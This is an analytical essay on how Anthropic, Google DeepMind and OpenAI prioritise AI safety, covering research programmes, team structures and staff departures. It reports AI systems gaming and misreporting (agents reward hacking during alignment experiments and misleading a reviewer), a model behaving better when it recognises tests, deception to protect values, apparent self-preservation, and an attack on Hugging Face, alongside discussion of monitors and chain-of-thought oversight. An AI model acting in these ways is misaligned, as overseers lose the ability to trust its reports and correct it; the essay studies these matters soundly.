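Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In their simplest example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers alone then comes to prefer owls as well.

Reasoning written by a misaligned model can make a student model trained on it misaligned, even when the reasoning looks fine. Rigorous filtering doesn't prevent this, so a person who read every training example might find nothing to remove.

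The effect occurs only if developers built the teacher and the student from the same base model. This suggests that the numbers carry some trace of the teacher's internal workings that affects only a model built in the same way, rather than a message that any reader could decode. This limitation also makes the risk easier to reduce, because a developer could generate its training data with an unrelated model.

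The finding in this study doesn't depend on any model hiding anything, so it concerns misalignment in general rather than scheming. It matters most for AI that speeds up its own development. If a company uses one model to write training data for a successor with the same base model, the successor could inherit an undetected fault.

The study is weaker evidence of Anthropic's priorities than its place on the programme page suggests, because the idea may have come from outside the company. Only the two lead authors were fellows. Others came from Truthful AI, the Alignment Research Center, Warsaw University of Technology and Berkeley, and one of the mentors, Owain Evans, works at Truthful AI.

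### Claude as an alignment researcher

In August 2026 Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 could find training methods that reduce ten common alignment failures. For each failure, four agents surveyed the research, and five more then worked in parallel on a small open model. Each of the five proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and shared its score with the others. A separate monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

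The score is the share of the gap to perfection that a method closes. If a model scores 0.4 on a benchmark before training and 0.85 afterwards, the method has closed (0.85 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 75 per cent of the gap. The researchers took the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so an agent whose method closed 90 per cent of the gap on two of them and none on a third would score zero.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

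Anthropic also compares the agents with 28 human safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On deception, Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap, while six human proposals closed an average of 20 per cent. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal by only 20 per cent. Each person had one attempt and couldn't revise their idea, whereas the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison, but they do show that agents costing about $4 an hour can search through far more methods than people paid $150 an hour.

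The choice of failures says more about what researchers can measure than about what Anthropic fears. Chen and colleagues picked failures that are widely studied and that a deployed model might plausibly show:

- Four are forms of misalignment, or close to it: deception, power seeking, reward hacking and sycophancy.
- Two involve an attacker: jailbreaks, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model is reading.
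- Four are faults that ordinary customers would notice or complain about: hallucination, concealed uncertainty, social bias and privacy violations.

The list doesn't include scheming. The deception benchmarks test whether a model under pressure will state something it knows to be false, which it can do without any long-term plan. Chen and colleagues deliberately avoided problems such as scalable oversight, where people can't easily tell whether a fix has worked and an automated researcher's mistakes could go unnoticed. Shah and Farquhar describe the same trade-off between important and tractable projects at Google DeepMind.

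Four months earlier, in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic had agents work on a harder problem, weak-to-strong generalisation, as a test case for scalable oversight. So the ten easier targets don't mean that the company had lost interest in the harder ones. The researchers also became more careful about their claims. They first titled the August study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, then later dropped "Reliably" and added "Well-characterized".

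The agents were supposed to be finding remedies for reward hacking, but they sometimes engaged in it themselves. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a better score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the monitor relied on agents revealing their intentions in their reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models might not do so.

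In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten failures, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning. The experiment is still an early case of the self-development that Anthropic says it worries about, because one AI model was helping to build a more capable one. Anthropic argues that capabilities research is already becoming automated and safety research has to keep pace.

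If this kind of research becomes routine, staff numbers will be an even worse guide to priorities. A company could move all its people off jailbreaks because AI agents had taken over the work, and an outsider would see only that the team was gone.

### What the format leaves out

A four-month fellowship suits questions that a small group can answer with about $60,000 of compute and models that anyone can use. It is poorly suited to studying reward hacking in Anthropic's largest training runs, because fellows mostly can't access them. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when agents work for days, and that studying them could take many long, expensive runs. They trained their own methods for half an hour. The small number of fellows' papers on long tasks is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic neglects such tasks.

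Fellows are expected to produce a public output, which further narrows the choice of projects. A mentor with a promising but dangerous idea, such as a way to make a model evade every known monitor, has a reason not to pitch it to someone who needs a paper by the end of the fellowship. Projects likely to end inconclusively are unattractive for the same reason.

The programme also helps Anthropic hire, because it can watch someone work for four months before deciding whether to make an offer. This is useful whatever the person works on, and Anthropic now uses the same length, stipend and compute budget to recruit in reinforcement learning and systems engineering. The programme's existence is therefore poor evidence of any safety priority, and the subjects that mentors propose are better evidence.

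Recruiting people to work on safety can still reflect a priority. If 35 per cent of 200 fellows joined, that is 70 people, nearly three times the size of OpenAI's Superalignment team when it closed. At $350,000 each, the lowest salary in the June advertisement for the Alignment team, they would cost $24.5 million a year, about the total cost of all the fellowships. Some may have left since, and others would have worked on safety elsewhere anyway. Anthropic says they joined to work full-time on AI safety, but it doesn't say which failures they work on. A breakdown of the 70 by team would be more informative than the list of papers, because Anthropic can reassign employees whenever its priorities change.

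## Google DeepMind's safety team structure

Google DeepMind's main group working on existential risk from AI is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah. The team published accounts of its work in 2024, early 2025 and July 2026. Comparing them shows how its plans changed as models improved, and whether it began to worry about different failures or only came to prefer other ways of addressing the same ones.

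### The sub-teams from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team had two parts. AGI Alignment included interpretability and amplified oversight, and Frontier Safety wrote Google's safety framework and tested models for dangerous capabilities. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) named amplified oversight, frontier safety and interpretability as the team's "big bets". A separate group, Gemini Safety, worked on safety training for the Gemini models in use at the time.

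The two halves still existed in early 2025, when Google DeepMind advertised for new staff and said the biggest change would be much more work on monitoring. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar were describing seven areas of research. Farquhar and Shah (2026) mention an eighth, stress testing, in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*.

The last column of the table is an interpretation, since the team doesn't sort its work by failure mode.

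| Area | 2024 | Early 2025 | July 2026 | Failure mode it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified oversight | Big bet | Part of AGI Alignment | Separate area, mostly experiments on debate | Humans cannot check the model's work |
| Interpretability | Big bet, focused on sparse autoencoders | Part of AGI Alignment | Separate area, focused on practical uses | Several, including scheming and misuse |
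| Frontier safety | Big bet, mostly on misuse | The other half of the team | Risk assessment and mitigations, shared with many Google teams | Misuse, AI speeding up its own development, loss of control |
| Causal alignment | Long-running research | Not mentioned | Separate area | Misalignment in general |
| Control and monitorability | Planned | Largest planned change | Separate area | Scheming and loss of control |
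| Alignment evaluations | Not separate | Planned tests and monitors for deceptive models | Separate area | Scheming |
| Deep alignment | None | None | New | Misalignment of near-future Gemini models |
| Stress testing | None | None | New | Misalignment in general |

Causal alignment is the most theoretical of these areas. Its researchers study how much experiments on an agent's behaviour can reveal about its beliefs and goals. They have proved, for example, that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of the world, and that an observer can work out that model from what the agent does.

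The team grew out of two earlier groups, which DeepMind described in an old recruitment notice. The Alignment Team worked on AI systems that knowingly act against their designers' wishes. The Scalable Alignment Team worked on getting capable agents to do what people want when people struggle to judge what that is. Most rows of the table still concern these two problems.

OpenAI repeatedly reorganised its safety staff in roughly the same period, while Google DeepMind mostly added to its existing teams. This comparison makes Google DeepMind look a little more stable than it may have been, because accounts published months or years apart can't show short-lived changes between them, and journalists, who might have reported such changes, followed OpenAI's team more closely. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, part of an outside survey of AI safety research, lists a Loss of Control group that combined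 control with alignment evaluations. By July 2026 that name was no longer used and the two subjects had separate headings.

### From superintelligence to Gemini

For years the team preferred conceptual research that might work even for superintelligence. It avoided Gemini's current problems because they took a lot of effort to work on and seemed unlike the dangers it expected later. Researchers on deep alignment now look for methods that should carry over to future AI systems, then work with the Gemini teams to get them into the product. They have studied how supervised fine-tuning (training a model on example answers) shapes Gemini's safety, why simple filters on those examples fail, and whether training on specially written documents can give a model good principles.

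Shah and Farquhar give three reasons for the change. They think today's models probably resemble the ones that will greatly speed up AI research, so methods that align today's models have a good chance of working on those later ones. Some properties may also persist from one generation of models to the next, as readable reasoning has so far. And if progress is fast, a Gemini model only slightly ahead of today's could be doing the AI research, so it would need to be aligned.

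The team is still concerned about misalignment, but it now thinks the danger could come from an earlier model than it previously expected. It also links misalignment to AI speeding up its own development, as Anthropic did in its May 2025 policy. The change is partly about timing and partly about which research will still be useful later.

The change is also smaller than it sounds. Farquhar and Shah say they still focus on systems much more capable than today's, though they usually mean AI with roughly human intelligence and an advantage in speed, not superintelligence. They admit that this focus probably made them late to start useful work on current models. Such an admission is surprising in a recruitment post, which makes the rest of their explanation easier to believe.

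A company unworried about misalignment could have made the same change, because a better-behaved Gemini is also a better product. The team's other plans are harder to explain commercially. Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) lists five hiring priorities: deep alignment, stress testing, interpretability, agent control and amplified oversight. Agent control covers models that Google uses internally, and amplified oversight is for models that don't exist yet, so few customers would notice if Google dropped either.

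### The sparse autoencoder decision

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Each number usually contributes to many different concepts, so researchers learn little by reading them one at a time. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to rewrite such a list as a sum of simpler patterns:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

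Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a fixed pattern, and each *f* is the strength of that pattern in this piece of text. The method is called sparse because training pushes nearly all of the many thousands of *f*s to zero for any one input. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match one concept a person could understand, such as "legal language" or, ideally, "deceiving the user".

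The interpretability team spent much of 2024 on this method. It judged its progress by how accurately a few patterns could reproduce the original activations, but nobody knew how accurate the copy had to be before it was useful for safety.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore tried the method on the practical task of detecting when a user is asking for something harmful. They compared it with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the prompt if the total is high enough. They trained both methods on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capitals.

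The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used only one of the autoencoder's patterns couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 patterns, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's copy of the activations, so the copy had probably lost some information about harmful intent.

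The autoencoder did help the researchers find a flaw in their own data, where formatting such as closing brackets gave away the answer. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. Two of that study's five researchers also worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

Smith and colleagues said their own result alone would not have made them change course. They moved most of their effort elsewhere because other groups had also reported failures, and because they thought a real breakthrough would have produced clear successes by then. Later evidence from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* supports them. The paper tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of the designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, even though their reconstructions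 captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

The team still considers the method good for finding things nobody thought to look for, and since the decision it has released a second set of autoencoders for outside researchers.

The team had also given up its larger ambition of completely reverse-engineering a model. The podcast host Rob Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability work, thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) argued for research that people can check on today's models through tasks tied to a safety goal.

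Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction in the model's activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts, then subtracted it to make the model less aware of being tested. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Despite years of work on them, sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple technique.

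Of the three changes, this is the clearest case of researchers changing their minds about a method rather than a danger. They still want to detect deceptive models and, for instance, now use interpretability to investigate suspicious behaviour. In one case, they found that a model's apparent attempts to preserve itself came from ambiguous instructions. But the first big practical use of the simpler probes has been against misuse, in Gemini's production safeguards. Someone who looked only at the work that reached the product might conclude that the interpretability team had become more worried about misuse than scheming.

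Some researchers think the loss of ambition matters more than the change of method. In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic wrote that much of AI safety no longer aspires to solve misalignment, though he considered this team's work more principled than his main targets. Others replied that most progress comes from small steps, which can greatly reduce the risk. They disagree about whether safety requires a deep theory of intelligence, and a team deeply worried about misalignment could hold either view.

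### Frontier safety spreads across Google

In 2024, a small team led frontier safety for all of Google. It worked mainly on misuse, with some work on misalignment. According to Shah and Farquhar, a "huge number of teams across Google" shared the work by July 2026, while their own team still assessed severe risks and advised executives.

One reason was that the job had grown as Google's framework expanded to cover misalignment, manipulation and a tier for less severe risks. The remedies also require changes to systems that other people run. Adding probes to Gemini's production systems, for example, affected many parts of the infrastructure, and the team credits the framework with getting Google to start that work early enough.

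The list of feared failures did get longer. Shah and Farquhar say Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in a safety framework, though this is true only if misalignment is counted separately from the autonomy category that OpenAI already had. But what it takes to put safeguards into a large company's products better explains why the work spread to other teams.

OpenAI's dispersal of Preparedness looks similar on paper, the main difference being that Google DeepMind kept a central team to assess the risks together. But the description of Google's version comes from people who helped build it, and nobody outside the company has reported whether the other Google teams give the work much time.

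This also makes the hiring priorities harder to interpret. None of the five areas is mainly about misuse, which would suggest that the team's next researchers will work mostly on misalignment. But Google may be hiring just as many people to work on misuse in other departments, whose advertisements wouldn't mention this team.

### What the team keeps to itself

The amplified oversight group spends most of its effort on experiments with debate, but had not published any of its recent ones by July 2026. Its earlier results were mixed. In 2024 the researchers reported that a weak judge who heard two models debate did much worse than one who could read all the relevant information, although theory predicted that they would perform similarly. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, the debate didn't help the judge at all. The researchers thought the arguments were good but the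 models judged them poorly, so they planned to train better judges.

In early 2025 the team hoped to show by the end of the year that debate could beat strong alternatives on a realistic task. The lack of a paper could mean that the experiments failed, weren't finished, or produced a useful training method that Google wanted to keep private. Amplified oversight was still a hiring priority in July 2026, so the team evidently hadn't given up on the problem.

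Most of the team's work on mitigations is unpublished too, so the table of sub-teams is a better guide to what the team does than its publication list.

Google also leaves some test results out of its safety reports. Its report on Gemini 3 Pro gave no figures for a test that was important in ruling out a critical level of cyber ability. Shah told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that the test was good enough to support the decision but still changing, so publishing the details would have made later results hard to compare. He sees these reports as a record that Google has made a formal decision, and thinks papers are a better place for evidence. This is a reasonable division, but it leaves outsiders unable to check a launch decision when it is made.

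### Shah's view of the risk

Wiblin says he interviewed Shah on 4 December 2025. Shah said he was speaking only for himself. He thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of work, including his own career, but he doesn't think any argument shows it to be the default outcome.

Shah's first reason is that developers reward models for tasks lasting a week or a month at most, whereas taking over the world would require a much longer-term goal. Short-term cheating might still generalise into long-term ambition, but he doesn't think people should predict that.

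He is also unconvinced by most existing examples of scheming. Some look to him like a model playing an evil AI from science fiction. In others, a model deceived its developers to protect a value they had given it, such as refusing to help with harm, and he thinks it's debatable whether that counts as misalignment.

He expects researchers to see many of the problems early enough to work on them. He accepts that safety methods would also have to work on a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to succeed. He takes little comfort from today's well-behaved models, because people can still follow their reasoning, and he became worried about models whose reasoning people can't follow.

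Shah said that catching a model inserting a security flaw to steal its own weights would change his mind. He gave the interview seven months before OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, so it doesn't show what he thought of that attack.

A team can therefore concentrate on misalignment even though its leader thinks a catastrophe from it is unlikely. Google DeepMind's list of sub-teams shows that Shah thinks the risk is worth a great deal of effort, but an outsider would be wrong to infer from it that he expects the company's models to turn against people.

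Shah considers implementation harder than deciding what to do. Gemini is a single set of weights that has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, such as following instructions, running quickly and speaking many languages. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly worsen performance on any of the others. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't solve every problem. As a result, Shah says, a company can make only a few safety improvements at a time. He advises outsiders to think of AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile, and to show them exactly what to change and why it won't hurt anything else.

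If he is right, the lack of a safeguard is only weak evidence that Google isn't worried about the failure it would prevent. The few improvements Google does adopt are better evidence of its priorities, because each takes a place that could have gone to another. Google has deployed probes against misuse in Gemini and now monitors some of the agents it uses internally, but outsiders can't see which proposals it passed over in favor of these.

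### The team's priorities and Google's

The team's structure is also a poor guide to what Google's executives want, because researchers mostly choose their own projects. In early 2025 they had to persuade Shah that a project could plausibly reduce the risk, and find enough colleagues to join them. Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, but called the number completely made up. In Frontier Safety, one half of the team, managers assigned people to tasks more often, so it was probably a better indication of what the company wanted.

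Shah's team can advise against a launch but can't prevent one. If Shah objects, he goes to his manager, Anca Dragan, who can take the recommendation higher, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule them both. Dragan began as head of safety and now also helps lead the later stages of Gemini's training. This gives the safety team an ally with real influence over the product, but it also makes her partly responsible for delivering it.

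In a recruitment notice, Google DeepMind conceded that some of the people involved in its decisions don't take AGI safety seriously and that urgent business can push it aside. It also said that none of the team's projects was short of compute, though it was trying to attract applicants. Kahn's sources, by contrast, said that Superalignment was short of compute.

The notice makes a stronger argument from history. DeepMind's founders were already interested in AGI safety in 2010, when association with it hurt a researcher's reputation, and the company has had a safety team since 2016. A company interested only in appearances would not have started then. This is good evidence about the founders, but they no longer have the final say over Gemini.

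Symbolic sacrifices are unlikely to reveal Google DeepMind's safety priorities, because Shah objects to making them. He says he will do what matters for safety but will refuse requests to "pay costs to signal allegiance" to people worried about existential risk. He also prefers not to make firm commitments, since research may show that a promised measure was a mistake. If Google follows the same policy, a lack of such sacrifices is weaker evidence of how worried it is than it would be at a company that likes to make them. Shah would rather have outside auditors spend a long time inside each company, learn the details and publish what they find. Such audits would also provide an independent account of his team, which is currently missing.

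## Departures of safety staff

The public depends heavily on former employees for criticism of a developer's safety work, and will until outside auditors can spend long periods inside AI companies, as Shah would like. A resignation seems to be better evidence than a published statement because quitting can cost a researcher a large salary and valuable shares. But people leave every company, often for reasons unrelated to its priorities, and the few who explain why publicly may not resemble the rest.

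### How many left OpenAI in 2024

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI that April, estimated that nearly half of its AGI safety staff had left. He said that about 30 people had been working on the subject and only about 16 remained (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). These figures are his estimates and don't come from company records, but Goldman names ten others who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and Schulman.

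The percentage of safety staff who left depends on who is counted. AGI safety here means research on keeping future systems from causing a catastrophe, not work on stopping ChatGPT from giving offensive answers. The Superalignment team still had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it, so they were probably most of the 30 people Kokotajlo counted. If he had included everyone doing any kind of safety work, the percentage would have been much lower. Fourteen departures from a group of 200, the recent total for OpenAI, would be 7 per cent.

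The estimate also counts people rather than projects. Kokotajlo said some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could continue similar work. His figures don't show whether OpenAI hired replacements.

### Comparing the losses with ordinary turnover

OpenAI's overall turnover was high, but not high enough to make the loss of 14 people out of 30 unremarkable. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through LinkedIn profiles, found that 67 per cent of OpenAI's employees were still there two years after joining, compared with 80 per cent at Anthropic and 78 per cent at DeepMind. These employees had joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*.

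If people left OpenAI at a steady rate, two-year retention of 67 per cent would mean that about 87.5 per cent remained after eight months (0.67^(8/24)). A group of 30 would then lose about four people between January and late August 2024, when Kokotajlo gave his estimate. Even over two years, ordinary turnover would explain only about ten departures.

The AGI safety staff therefore left unusually fast, but their 14 departures aren't independent pieces of evidence. Kokotajlo said that nobody had coordinated them and that people were "individually giving up". Still, most of those who left had probably worked under the same leaders, faced the same shortage of compute and seen the same team close. Researchers also often leave when a manager they admire does. A single decision by OpenAI's executives could have caused most of the resignations.

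Newer figures cover research and engineering staff in general. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports that the data company Zeki analysed 20,900 of these staff at ten companies, comparing how many people each company hired with how many left.

| Company | Staff remaining after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
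| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026, down from 12 in the second quarter of 2023 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

A company can have a high ratio of hires to departures in the last column because few people leave or because it is hiring very quickly. Zeki's growth figures help separate the two. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97 per cent a year, and Anthropic's by 152 per cent. If those rates held in 2025, OpenAI's hires minus its departures equalled 0.97 of its starting headcount. Its hires were 5.7 times its departures, so the difference was 4.7 times its departures, which would have been 0.97/4.7, or about 21 per cent of starting headcount. The same calculation for Anthropic gives 1.52/21, or about 7 per cent. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies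 at about 9 per cent.

These estimates are rough. Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* gives a SignalFire figure from summer 2025 of 2.68 engineers hired for each one Anthropic lost, about an eighth of Zeki's ratio. The two firms counted different kinds of staff, and both relied on public information. Such errors would not easily explain OpenAI's losses in 2024, since even doubling its ordinary departure rate would account for only about seven of the 14.

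Fast growth can also make turnover look worse than it is. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned around the start of October 2026. He wrote that three and a half years had made him "among the longest-tenured employees at the company", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). If staff numbers grow by 97 per cent a year, they multiply by nearly 11 in three and a half years, so Robinson would have been in the longest-serving tenth of the staff even if nobody had ever left.

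### The quieter departures from Google DeepMind

More of Google DeepMind's safety staff have probably left than the few whose departures are public. In 2024 a DeepMind researcher put the number of people working there on AGI alignment and frontier safety at 30 to 50. At a two-year retention rate of 78 per cent, about 12 per cent of a group leave each year, which would be four to six people. Ten or more have therefore probably left since then through ordinary turnover alone, and newspapers reported almost none of these departures.

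The silence is better evidence that there was no sudden exodus than that the people who left were content. If half of Shah's team had resigned within eight months, outside researchers who work with them would probably have noticed. Discontent could more easily have gone unreported, because journalists pay more attention to OpenAI and some of those who left may have had contractual or personal reasons to keep quiet.

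Destinations are known only for DeepMind's researchers and advanced engineers as a whole, not for its safety staff separately. According to Zeki, 25 per cent of those who left in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist who moved to Anthropic earlier, wrote that he did so because people there cared about the same safety problems as he did and would let him concentrate on them, as reported by 王 in the Chinese-language article *人才反向流動8倍差距！Anthropic憑什麼讓OpenAI工程師投靠？*.

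Alex Turner's resignation is the best-documented departure from DeepMind's safety staff. He worked on alignment there for more than two years and resigned in June 2026, after Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* quotes his complaint that the contract placed no restrictions on "killer robots or mass AI spying". The contract does say that the system isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions about how to use the technology.

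A Google spokesperson said the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. Google had said in May that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Turner replied that these commitments weren't binding.

Turner objected to what a customer might do with a model that works as intended, a concern closest to misuse, but an outsider who knew only his job might count his resignation as evidence that Google neglects misalignment. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She also told colleagues that racing to deploy agentic AI was "a terrible idea", according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer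 Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). Other DeepMind staff had left or were preparing to leave over the Pentagon agreement, according to a BBC report relayed in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

### The reasons people gave

The table sorts the main public resignations by whether the person cited a failure mode, the company's culture or its strategy as their reason for leaving. Some reasons fit more than one heading.

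| Person | Employer and work | Left | Main stated reason | What it names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance research | April 2024 | OpenAI was close to AGI and unready for it | Strategy |
| Leike | OpenAI, co-led Superalignment | May 2024 | Safety had lost out to products | Culture |
| Brundage | OpenAI, led AGI Readiness | October 2024 | More freedom to publish | Independence |
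| Sharma | Anthropic, led safeguards research | February 2026 | The world was in "peril" | Nothing specific |
| Turner | Google DeepMind, alignment research | June 2026 | A military contract without binding limits | Misuse |
| Coxon | Anthropic, research on training models | September 2026 | A race to self-improving superintelligence | Strategy, and AI speeding up its own development |
| Robinson | OpenAI, safety reports | October 2026 | The company fixes problems only as they arise | Culture |
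| Liguori | Google DeepMind, engineering | October 2026 | Military contracts | Misuse |

Leike and Robinson both blamed OpenAI's culture, more than two years apart. Leike's resignation is better evidence of a particular failure because he co-led Superalignment. But he complained publicly that "safety culture and processes" had suffered, which is general enough that a bioweapons specialist could have said the same.

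Robinson described the culture's problems more fully in an essay for The Atlantic. He argued that OpenAI had succeeded by trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", and that those failures grow as systems become more capable. This is a criticism of the approach Altman and Brockman defended in their reply to Leike, because testing current models and correcting what goes wrong works only while the mistakes are survivable.

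According to Mint, Robinson also asked AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and said they need new science to ensure that models "make safe choices when we aren't looking" before they build much more capable systems. The second request comes close to describing scheming, but it also covers an agent that exceeds its instructions on a long unsupervised task. OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and monitoring models earlier in training, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

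Kokotajlo's complaint was more about strategy. He thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails". He described a chilling effect on research into AGI risks and said communications and lobbying staff increasingly influenced what colleagues could publish. He also accused the company of betraying a 2022 plan in which developers would test for dangerous capabilities, promise to respond to them and use the results as a model for legislation. When California proposed a law of that kind in 2024, OpenAI opposed it.

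OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, but did not say whether the staff had left or why. Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought at the time that AI safety researchers were exaggerating the threat to humanity. Someone who agreed with them might welcome a shift from AGI safety to other work, but would still have to accept that OpenAI's priorities had changed.

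Brundage gave a milder reason for leaving, which was that OpenAI's restrictions on what he could publish had become too much for him. He accepted that companies may reasonably restrict what employees publish, and he had helped write OpenAI's own rules. OpenAI offered to support his independent work. His exit is evidence about how willing OpenAI is to let staff speak freely, which affects research on every failure mode.

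Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left the company in February 2026, in a week when researchers also resigned from OpenAI (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* quotes his warning that the world was in "peril". The warning is too broad to link to one failure, and his job doesn't narrow it down much, because the safeguards researchers worked on both misuse and misalignment. The warning also doesn't show that Anthropic in particular was careless.

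Jacob Coxon was more specific when he left Anthropic seven months later. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, so he wasn't safety staff in the usual sense. He said both companies were racing towards "self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). MPR News reported that he also worried about unsafe development practices and people underestimating what AI could do (*Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

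Coxon said staff at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas staff at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, Anthropic has the concern that OpenAI lacks but won't make the sacrifice it seems to require. Few outsiders could make this comparison from documents, since both companies publish warnings about superintelligence.

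Two senior researchers at Anthropic publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Amodei did not dismiss the complaint about pace, and after the resignation he and Altman both endorsed slowing the most advanced AI development.

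### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in autumn 2026, after a leak about the internal design of its models. The three had given the most precise warning of 2026, about designs that would let models reason for longer without writing down as many of their steps. Overseers would then lose much of the chain of thought, which OpenAI's researchers had used to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

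Balesni and others at OpenAI had drafted a proposal in August for developers to agree not to build such models. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside OpenAI who had made a similar proposal. Balesni says the company had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI then began an investigation.

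According to Hindustan Times, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. It says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings.

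The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

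Outsiders can't settle this dispute without the evidence from the investigation. Even if the researchers' account is entirely correct, the dismissals would be poor evidence that OpenAI doesn't care about monitorability. A company that valued its secrets highly might fire suspected leakers whatever they were campaigning for. OpenAI had also hired Korbak and Balesni after they led a well-known 2025 paper on preserving readable chains of thought, which suggests that someone there wanted this work. The warning is more useful because it is specific about which property of a model is at risk and what kind of design would destroy it, and outsiders can check it when OpenAI's next models appear.

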